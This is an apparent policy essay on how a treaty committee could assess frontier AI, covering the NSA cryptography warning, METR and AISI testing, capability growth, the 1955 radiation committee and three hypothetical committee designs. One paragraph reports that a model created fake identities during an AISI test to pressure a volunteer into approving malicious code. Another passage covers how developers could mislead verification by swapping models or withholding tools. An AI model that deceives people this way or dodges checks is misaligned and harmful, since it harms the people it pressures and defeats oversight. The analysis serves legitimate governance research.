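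Britain's statement cleared up one confusion about the NSA's warning. Anthropic had published an unrelated paper on quantum attacks that Monday, and many people could have thought the warning referred to it. The statement also gave people some reason to believe the warning, because Britain has the expertise to recognise a false claim and would suffer some embarrassment if it endorsed one. An intelligence service that tells the world a cipher is weak also loses the chance to exploit the weakness secretly, which makes the warning more believable than a reassurance would have been.

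But Britain got its information from the US government, so it was not an independent second source. It referred questions about the discoverer to the NSA, and Whitehouse did not explain who had checked the mathematics. Britain's account might satisfy Canada or Australia, but Russia or China would learn mainly that two close allies were telling the same story. The recommended remedy is also an American standard, and suspicious governments will remember that in 2014 the US standards agency dropped a random-number generator after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a flaw in it.

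A government could still act sensibly without believing everything in the warning. The move to post-quantum cryptography was already advisable, so the warning only strengthened the case for it. The warning was much less helpful for deciding how fast to move. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up immediately, and the two companies brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems move by the end of 2030. An outsider can't tell whether these dates differ because each party read the evidence differently or just because they have different systems to protect.

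Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security", so the danger would come from other states. The governments with the most reason to want the details, those that fear American or British spying, are also the least likely to get them. Neither country would give such a briefing to a committee of nearly two hundred delegations, several of them from hostile states. The American and British delegates could sign a finding that the flaws were real, but the other delegates would have to decide whether to believe them.

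### Interpreting what the tests show

An assessor with full access must still work out what the results mean. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that risks from automated research were low. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk.

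METR and Anthropic at least had access to the same material. But in the November assessment too, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and staff at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing all the evidence would have let others join the argument without settling it.

Engineers have a standard method for estimating a system's danger from evidence about its components. For a nuclear reactor, they start with a disaster such as a damaged core, list the combinations of failures that could cause it, and give each a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method transfers badly to AI. The method assumes that people can specify most failures in advance, whereas a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. The European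 Union's code of practice for AI developers asks for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is. Their workshop with 22 experts produced a structured list of open questions.

Two delegates can accept that a model passed a hacking test, yet one can argue that the test was realistic and the other that defenders would have noticed the attack. Officials therefore have more room than climate negotiators to disagree in good faith, and also to disguise a political position as a technical one.

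### Who can run the tests

Governments have begun to build their own capacity to assess frontier AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, probably the best staffed, had more than a hundred technical staff by 2025, and most similar institutes are much smaller. The British institute builds realistic practice networks for AI models to attack. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two models had solved the hardest of these networks, which contained no planted flaw. Britain's cyber security agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet.

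Such tests also require the skill to contain the model. According to Anthropic, during another of the institute's tests Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real volunteer into approving malicious code for a public software project. Bot Mutiny reported that the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. An inexperienced team working for a treaty committee could easily be worse at containing a model than the institute was.

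In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The administration later declined to give a nonprofit key documents about the framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Other governments would find it hard to judge an American test result without knowing the terms on which companies agreed to the test. A platform from NIST, the US standards agency, seems more open. It grades models in selected areas on data made for the purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

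The international network of such institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The members met in Seoul in July 2026, just after completing their first guide to best practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

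The network's joint tests have been modest. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, its use of several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarising a text. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In the next exercise, network members tested two other models in ten languages and found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. In 2025 they moved on to AI agents, testing for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

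These exercises are useful practice for a treaty because they show how much honest laboratories' results can differ, before anyone accuses another of cheating. But the first two used models that researchers could download. Joint testing has so far not required a company to give a foreign institute access to an unreleased system, or a government to accept a finding that hurt its own industry.

Few countries could take part even in this. The network has eight members from outside the European Union. Adding the 27 EU states, plus China and India, which have their own safety bodies, brings the total to 37 states. This count is generous because it credits every EU country with the Union's shared office, and because joining a network does not prove that an institute can test a frontier model. A treaty with as many members as the UNCCD would have about 160 others.

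Even the governments with institutes draw on a small pool of people. METR works with Britain's institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If all three agreed about a model, they might be relying on some of the same staff and methods.

A committee with a seat for every party would thus give equal votes to delegations with very unequal means of judging the evidence. Most delegates on the climate panel don't run climate models, but universities in their countries can check the work of those who do. On an AI committee, delegates from countries without testing capacity would have to choose which testers to believe, and might follow their allies. They could still do useful work without a laboratory. A delegate from Senegal, for example, could ask why nobody tested a model in Wolof, or why a safety claim relies on a company survey.

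Placing scientists from these countries inside the testing teams would be a partial remedy. Each region would then have somebody who had watched the tests and could explain them at home. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which would suit this arrangement. A few cleared people would see the sensitive evidence, and everybody else would get the methods and conclusions. But the host states would have to agree on whom to clear, and would presumably fight over it.

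### How quickly a finding ages

The UN AI Panel reported that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The best-known measure of this kind is METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months. The table applies this formula to the schedules of existing bodies.

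| Product | Usual interval | Growth if doubling takes seven months | Growth if doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel, annual report | 1 year | 3 times | 8 times |
| CST, ordinary session | About 2 years | 11 times | 64 times |
| IPBES, assessment | About 3 years | 35 times | 512 times |
| UNCCD, flagship report under the 2026 rules | About 4 years | 116 times | 4,096 times |
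| IPCC, full assessment | 6 to 7 years | Over 1,200 times | Over 260,000 times |

The lower rows are calculations rather than forecasts, and nobody knows how to measure a 260,000-fold increase. The growth rate has also changed. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's early 2026 figures, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027.

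The CST met in August 2026 and will meet next in 2028. Suppose an equivalent committee for AI had reported in 2026 that the best models could complete tasks that take a skilled person an eight-hour working day. This is plausible. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could complete tasks of around three hours, according to Understanding AI, and a year of growth at the slower rate would bring that to nearly ten.

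Suppose also that the parties then allowed companies to run agents with only a daily human check, on the grounds that an agent could not complete anything longer than a day's work alone. At the slower rate, the horizon would reach sixteen hours by March 2027, and the reason for the rule would be gone. When the delegates met again in August 2028, the horizon would be 86 hours at the slower rate, a little over two working weeks, or 512 hours at the faster rate, nearly thirteen working weeks. The committee's finding would have been badly wrong for most of the two years between meetings.

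The example simplifies a good deal. Test tasks are tidier than real jobs, a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable, and a tenfold longer horizon does not mean ten times the danger. Measurement is also getting harder as models approach the top scores on existing tests, and METR cited this as one limit of its work at Anthropic. But even if the trend were half as fast as the slower estimate, the horizon would still more than triple between sessions.

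Some findings would last longer. Small changes in method can alter a test score, which will probably be as true in 2028 as it was in 2024, and advice on how to run a test safely will probably still hold too. A slow committee could reasonably write about these topics and leave the abilities of particular models to a smaller group working between sessions, much as the UNCCD now allows for fast-track assessments.

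The technical work can be done in months. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published a week after it finished. Treaty bodies take longer mainly because they give governments time to nominate people, comment on drafts and negotiate wording. If a committee worked faster, its poorer members would have to accept more of the testers' findings without checking them.

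## The argument over a committee of officials for AI, premise by premise

Secrecy and speed would be problems for any body that tried to assess frontier AI. The dispute over using officials is about whom governments would believe. Nobody seems to have published either side's full argument as it applies to AI, so the two below are reconstructions, although others have put forward several of their premises.

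### The case against

1. Members who answer to governments will shade their findings.
2. Rival governments know this and discount what those members say.
3. A finding that governments discount cannot serve as common ground.
4. So a committee of officials cannot assess frontier AI credibly.

Many people believe that such members shade their findings. Akhtar-Schuster and colleagues come close to this view, warning that scientists who feel they represent a government lose autonomy. Participants in a workshop run by Jackson and colleagues thought the IPCC's consensus rule had exposed it to governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and noted that it has tended to understate the pace of climate change. They expected a body for AI to face similar pressure, because developers have commercial and geopolitical reasons to make their systems look safe. But scientists can also become more cautious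 without government involvement. The UN AI Panel does not accept edits from governments, and its co-chair still called its first report a floor.

The UN's radiation committee is a serious counterexample. In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were testing nuclear weapons in the open air, and the fallout drifted across borders. In 1955 the UN set up a scientific committee on the effects of radiation, to which fifteen governments each sent a scientist as their representative. Conditions strongly favoured shading the findings to suit governments. The records of the UN General Assembly (1955) show that the United States had already declared that properly safeguarded tests did not threaten human health. Britain opposed asking the committee for a collective evaluation of the reports it received, arguing that even geneticists from the same country rarely agreed.

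The committee nevertheless produced a report in 1958 that both superpowers praised. Sweden's delegate told the UN General Assembly (1958) that the members had adopted its scientific parts unanimously. They split over one paragraph, where the Soviet Union wanted a blunter statement that test explosions must stop contaminating the environment. The majority chose milder wording, and the Soviet version went into a footnote. IAEA's *UNSCEAR*, a short history of the committee, credits this report and its 1962 successor with providing the scientific grounds for the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. Politics surely contributed more to the treaty than the reports did, but the superpowers were at least not arguing from rival accounts of the science.

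According to the American delegate, the committee's estimates of radiation doses were also very close to those in a 1956 study by the US National Academy of Sciences. But the Academy's scientists had carefully negotiated their study with the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme. The match is therefore poor evidence that the committee's members were unbiased, and the negotiation suggests that governments can influence outside experts too.

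The radiation committee had an advantage that an AI committee would lack, because anybody with the right instruments could measure fallout. Sweden was taking its own measurements, and the United States had helped to set up 94 monitoring facilities in 14 countries. India's delegate complained that countries reported quite different values for strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests, but other scientists could at least take new readings. A government that slants a finding about an unreleased AI model runs much less risk of being found out. The premise is therefore too broad as a general claim, but reasonable for frontier AI.

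The claim that rivals discount such findings is mostly a reconstruction. India came close to making it in 1955, when its delegate declined to question the objectivity of Soviet or American scientists but suggested that uncommitted countries might be best qualified to examine the facts. The United States made a blunter version of the claim in February 2026, when it complained about bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

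However, a sensible rival doubts only the findings that suit the member's government, and gives extra weight to those that embarrass it. At the 1958 debate, the Soviet and American governments both trusted the committee's report enough to quote it. The Soviet delegate used its figures to attack American testing, saying that continued tests could cause 3.75 million cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within a generation. He did so even though an American had sat on the committee and about a fifth of the committee's papers had come from the United States. The American delegate called the report an important guide for doctors, scientists and governments, and pointed to its warning that the estimates were tentative.

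The weakest premise is that governments cannot agree on the basis of a finding that some of them do not fully trust. Suppose a treaty bars the open release of any model with at least a 2 per cent chance of causing a major blackout within a year. The committee's officials agree that the chance is "at least 5 per cent". A rival of the host government thinks they have understated the risk and puts the true figure at 30 per cent. Both governments still agree that the rule applies. The finding would fail to settle the matter only if the treaty's limit lay between their estimates, say at 10 per cent.

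A more defensible claim is that a discounted finding can't settle a dispute in which the remaining doubt decides who pays. This claim covers many of the questions a treaty on frontier AI would raise, but it doesn't show that officials cannot assess AI credibly. Most treaty parties have no frontier company, and they might believe a finding that neither rival accepts. The argument also doesn't compare officials with anyone else. Governments may discount independent scientists too, so the case against officials needs evidence that someone else would do better.

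### The case in favour

1. Governments act only on findings they have had a hand in.
2. A finding signed by rivals is worth more than one signed by outsiders.
3. States will show some evidence only to other states.
4. So if governments are to use an assessment of frontier AI, their own officials should make it.

Milder versions of the opening claim are common. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) recommends that scientists and policymakers create a UN report together, because taking part makes policymakers more willing to accept the findings. It acknowledges that the process would be slow and less independent. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) predicts that a report will get more publicity and have more effect on policy if member states support it. The word "only" in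 the opening claim is a reconstruction, and Britain's endorsement of the American cryptography warning in December 2026 refutes it, though the claim is more plausible between rivals.

Powerful states can be wary of outside scientists, and a 2024 vote may be an example. Ireland and New Zealand proposed an independent panel to study the effects of nuclear war. In a UN committee, 144 countries voted for it, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and the United States abstained, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UN Committee Advances Study of Nuclear War Effects Without US Support* (2024). All four have nuclear weapons, so they may have objected to the subject more than to the scientists. In that case, a panel of officials would have had the same reception.

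A better objection is that governments can influence a finding without writing it. They can choose the question, nominate experts and comment on drafts, as they do at the IPCC. Bommasani notes that scientists there can still veto changes to the summary that misstate the evidence. A committee of officials has no independent scientists to do this. Even if government participation is essential, that does not mean officials should write the findings.

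The argument that a rival's signature is valuable rests on the economic theory of advice, and it depends on the signatory knowing the facts and being free to refuse. The greatest danger is that the rivals share an interest. India raised this concern in 1955, when it warned against an "oligarchy" in atomic energy and asked for seats for Egypt and Mexico. If the United States and China agreed that frontier AI was fairly safe, a country with no AI companies to protect would do better to ask a few outsiders.

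The claim about secret evidence has some support. Pouget and colleagues observe that the first British-led report on AI safety had no means of taking in classified or proprietary data, whereas Britain's cyber agency learned of the flaws in current cryptography through classified channels. But this is the weakest part of the case in favour, because it also depends on states being willing to show the evidence to a committee that includes their rivals. In the cryptography case, the Americans briefed a close ally. Companies have also shown private testers material that they would probably never give to a foreign delegate.

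A committee of states can even have less data than a scientific body would. In 1955 India objected that the draft resolution would stop the radiation committee from using data from countries, including Communist China, that belonged to neither the UN nor its agencies. Britain replied that a UN inquiry had to respect UN decisions about which government represented each country. Three years later, India's delegate regretted that the committee, through no fault of its own, had received no information from a large part of the world.

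### Three designs

UNEP, the UN's environment programme, compared science bodies to help governments plan a new one. It found that their governing bodies differed most in whether the members were government representatives or experts serving in a personal capacity. A designer can also divide the work between officials and experts. The table sets out three ways to do this for a treaty on frontier AI.

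| | A: officials write | B: scientists write, officials commission | C: states test, scientists interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The COP or the committee's bureau | The committee of officials, though the scientists can start a short study themselves | Any party, or the panel of scientists |
| Who writes | A drafting group of government representatives | A panel of personal-capacity experts | Technical staff from the host, a rival and a third state record the results, and a panel of personal-capacity experts interprets them |
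| Who checks | The other delegations | Outside scientists, plus written comments from governments | The testing teams check each other's logs, and cleared outside scientists check the interpretation |
| Who approves | The full committee, by consensus | The panel alone | The testers sign the results, and the panel approves the interpretation |
| Who publishes | The treaty's secretariat | The panel, on the day the officials receive the report | The panel, which removes details that would help an attacker and says that it has done so |

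The radiation committee is the nearest precedent for design A, although its members were primarily scientists. The desertification committee has never written its own assessments, and the group that redesigned its advice in 2013 proposed a design close to B. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also resembles B, because its government-nominated advisers gave only technical feedback.

Morse and colleagues would let governments go further. Their council of 40 states could change the scientists' wording or approve the annual report by a two-thirds majority, without consensus. Any member could add a footnote of dissent, much as the Soviet Union did in 1958. If all 40 voted, altering a sentence would take 27 votes, so a host state and a few allies could not delete one the way governments did in Berlin. But 14 states could block the whole report by withholding approval. Morse and colleagues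 defend voting partly because it is faster, and they want a new report every year.

Pouget and colleagues doubt that one body can do everything. They propose a slow UN report with deep government involvement and a separate annual report on advanced AI led by independent scientists. The teams behind them could share advisers and observe each other's meetings. Separating the reports would protect the scientists' report from delay, but a government could quote whichever report it preferred.

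Design C builds on the joint tests by national AI institutes. The latest exercise is a limited precedent because it aimed mainly to improve test methods rather than to score models. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The United States did not take part, and China does not belong to the institutes' network. There is some interest within China, though. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, calls for countries to coordinate safety tests so that the evidence is comparable and open to review, but it is not a statement of the Chinese government's position.

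Taking part in a joint test may give a country little influence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that Kenya's part in designing the exercises grew over time, but that it still had no means of deciding for itself what counted as a safety problem in Kenya. The study recommends giving each participant direct access to the model, the lead on at least one strand of tests and the right to publish. A host state would find all three hard to grant for an unreleased system. The host's institute also has a conflict of interest if it helps local companies fix their models and then judges those models. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that no organisation should do both.

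### One allegation under each design

Arland and Belmar are two invented states in a treaty with about 190 parties. On 1 March, Arland alleges that a Belmar company has an unreleased model that can break into an electricity company's network and cut the power after a single instruction, with no further human help. Arland learned this from a spy and won't say more. In this example, the allegation is true. The model succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts in the company's own trials on a replica network. Only the company and Belmar's government know this.

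Under design A, the committee would have Arland's accusation, Belmar's denial and published tests of other models. Belmar's delegate may know nothing about the trials. On the desertification treaty's calendar, the next session could be almost two years away, though an emergency session might meet by the summer if Belmar did not object. The delegates could probably agree that "some advanced systems may be able to carry out parts of a cyberattack with limited human assistance". Everyone would have reason to believe this, because it is already true of models on the market, but it would not answer the accusation, and each country's allies would go on believing that country.

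Officials could produce a much more valuable statement if Belmar's delegate signed it to confirm that the model had succeeded, because nearly every government, including those that distrust Arland, would then have good reason to believe it. Belmar might sign if it expected the results to leak anyway or wanted to frighten an enemy. Otherwise it has strong reason to refuse, and because it might also refuse to sign a false accusation, the others would learn little from its refusal.

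Under design B, the scientists could start work in March without waiting for a session. They could draw on published research, tests of the company's released models and whatever the company chose to show them. A short study might take two months. They could write that public models complete most steps of such an attack, that a model able to complete all of them is plausible this year, and that they could not examine the model in question. If some members thought a complete attack unlikely, the report could include their view. Under the variant Morse and colleagues propose, a working group could publish the report as a preliminary draft without asking the council of states.

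Countries with no stake in the dispute would have good reason to believe the scientists' general statement, and electricity companies could act on it. Belmar could accept the statement because it contains no accusation, but Arland would find it too weak. If the company let the scientists study the model on terms like those METR had at Anthropic, the scientists might publish a direct answer, but other governments would have to accept it without seeing most of the evidence.

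Design C would produce evidence about the model itself, provided that Belmar compelled the company to cooperate. Engineers from Arland, Belmar and a third state would test the model on a replica network at a secure site in Belmar. This might take three months if the parties had agreed on the procedure and the site in advance, but otherwise the argument over procedure could continue until after the model had been replaced. Belmar would also object that Arland's engineers were getting a close look at a rival's technology and perhaps learning a working method of attack. As a compromise, Arland could choose the task and see the results while engineers from the third state handled the model.

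Suppose the model cuts the power in 4 of 20 attempts. The testers could sign a statement of that result, and the panel would add that the replica had no staff trying to stop the attack. Belmar would find the result hard to deny because its own engineers had watched. Other governments would have the same account from three states with different interests, which is about as good a reason to believe it as they could hope for.

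A failure would prove much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that testers can fail to draw out everything a model can do. Suppose the company removed some of the model's software tools and the model's success rate fell from 30 to 5 per cent. If one attempt does not affect the next, all 20 attempts would fail 36 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 per cent with the full tools. Sixty attempts with the weakened model would all fail only about 5 per cent of the time, so Arland should insist on more attempts as well as the right tools.

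The company could also hand over a different model. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, trustworthy outside tests need the developer's participation but not necessarily its honesty. For example, protected hardware could check that the model a company deploys is the one the testers examined. But if today's chips have flaws that nobody can repair, a reliable guarantee of this kind could take several years. Ruling out a hidden second model is even harder, since some of the checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would not reveal a large system that a state secretly used for cyberattacks. After 60 failures, Belmar's friends and many neutral governments might be satisfied, but Arland would not be, because it trusts its spy.

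Belmar might refuse the test. The panel could report the refusal within days, and some governments would take it as an admission. Others would reason that they would also refuse to give a rival's engineers access to their best system.

The company might then release the model in October. Scientists everywhere could test it, but the public version would probably have safeguards that make it refuse to attack a power company. To find out what the model could do in March, they would have to ask Belmar for a version without the safeguards.
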